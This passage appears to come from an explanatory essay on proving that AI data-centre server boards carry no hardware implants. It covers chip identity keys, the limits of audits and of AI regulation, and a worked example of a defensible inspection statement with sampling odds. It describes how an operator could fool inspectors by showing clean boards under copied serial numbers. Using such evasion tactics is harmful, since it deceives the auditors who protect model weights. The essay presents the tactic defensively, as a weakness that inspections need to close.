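An operator who wanted to hide implants, or a supplier who feared that inspectors would find some, could reverse the trick by showing the inspectors real, clean boards with the serial numbers of the boards in the racks. The sampling calculations would then be irrelevant, because the inspectors could examine 25,900 boards without seeing one from the cluster. Supermicro's 2018 audit had the same gap.

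A signature from a chip is much better evidence of a machine's identity than a sticker. Thiergart and colleagues want manufacturers to embed an identity key in each accelerator. An inspector could send a fresh random number to a running machine, record the key that signs it, watch a technician remove that machine, and check for the same key on the bench. A dummy server would fail this test. A clean board with a copied serial number would also fail, unless someone had moved the genuine chip onto it.

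The key identifies the chip and not the board around it, so the inspector also needs photographs of the board from before and after the move. He should choose the machine himself from a list of those doing work at that moment, and give the operator as little notice as possible, because a few hours might be enough to swap the board if a clean one is ready.

### Do outside audits reach the boards?

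An auditor who checks a company's internal controls normally reads its policies, interviews its staff and tests whether they follow procedures. He might confirm that the company has a rule for inspecting new servers without looking inside one. A reader who wants to know whether an audit covers implants should therefore check whether the auditor had the right to take a board out of a working rack and have a laboratory examine it.

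California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to let an auditor or anyone else examine a server. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, published in 2025, provides for independent security reviews. Developers who sign it must plan for threats from insiders and non-state attackers, among others, but the code does not require anyone to examine circuit boards.

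*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that auditors of the largest American data centres might check that nobody has tampered with the AI chips, including any features that report a chip's location. It suggests this for a later phase of regulation, and the check is aimed mostly at data centre owners who evade the rules by disabling location tracking. The victim of an implant may not know that anything has changed, and an auditor looking for disabled features could easily miss an added part that left them all working.

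An "independent" review can examine a company's sales rather than its hardware, as Supermicro's own investigation did in 2026. After the smuggling charges, two of its directors led an inquiry with an outside law firm and the forensic accountants AlixPartners, Fortune reports. They reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. That was a reasonable way to look for smuggling, but the result isn't evidence about the company's circuit boards. The description doesn't say how the team selected the other customers, so outsiders can't calculate what it would have missed.

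### A statement that a developer could defend

A defensible clean claim gives its scope, sample, method, detection rate, date and examiner. Here is one for the 100,000-board cluster, with invented figures:

> On 1 March 2027 the cluster contained 100,000 server boards of two models, at two sites. This statement covers those boards, but not network switches, power supplies, spare boards or the internal circuits of any chip. [Laboratory] chose 3,000 of the boards at random from the machines then in use. Its staff watched technicians remove each board and matched the identity keys of the board's chips to those of the running machine. [Developer] paid a fixed fee in advance and had no right to change or delay the report. The laboratory photographed and X-rayed every board in the sample and compared it with the design files and with reference boards from four batches. It also read the flash chips,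 but did not open any chips or record signals at the BMC's pins. In a blind trial, the laboratory found 45 of 50 working implants that an outside engineer had fitted to boards of the same models, so its true detection rate for those kinds of implant is probably at least 80%. In the sample, it found 212 parts that differed from the approved design, and X-rays and the manufacturer's records showed that all of them were approved substitutes or repairs. It found no implants. If 125 or more of the cluster's boards had carried implants of the kinds tested, the inspection would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. If ten had, the chance would have been about 22%. The laboratory finished its work on 30 June 2027 and has published its full report, including the raw data, under the name of its lead examiner.

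The 80% figure is deliberately lower than the laboratory's score of 90%. A laboratory with a true detection rate of 80% would find at least 45 of 50 implants about 5% of the time, so the trial can't exclude a rate that low with much confidence. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the smallest number of altered boards that the inspection could detect with 95% confidence from about 111 to about 125.

Readers need the list of exclusions more than any other part of the report, though it is the part a press office would most like to cut. For example, the laboratory made no recording at the BMC's pins, so it relied on cameras and X-rays to find any device that changes firmware in transit. The 212 unexpected parts should also stay in the report, because finding no differences across 3,000 boards from several batches would suggest that the inspection was not thorough.

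Someone who put the odds that ten boards carried implants at 1 to 40 would lower them only to about 1 to 51 after reading the statement. The developer could provide stronger evidence by inspecting all of its most sensitive machines or by adding a quick test for every board. It could also give the same boards to more than one laboratory, similar to the procedure for disputed specimens. For a headline, it could accurately say "no implants found in 3,000 of 100,000 boards."
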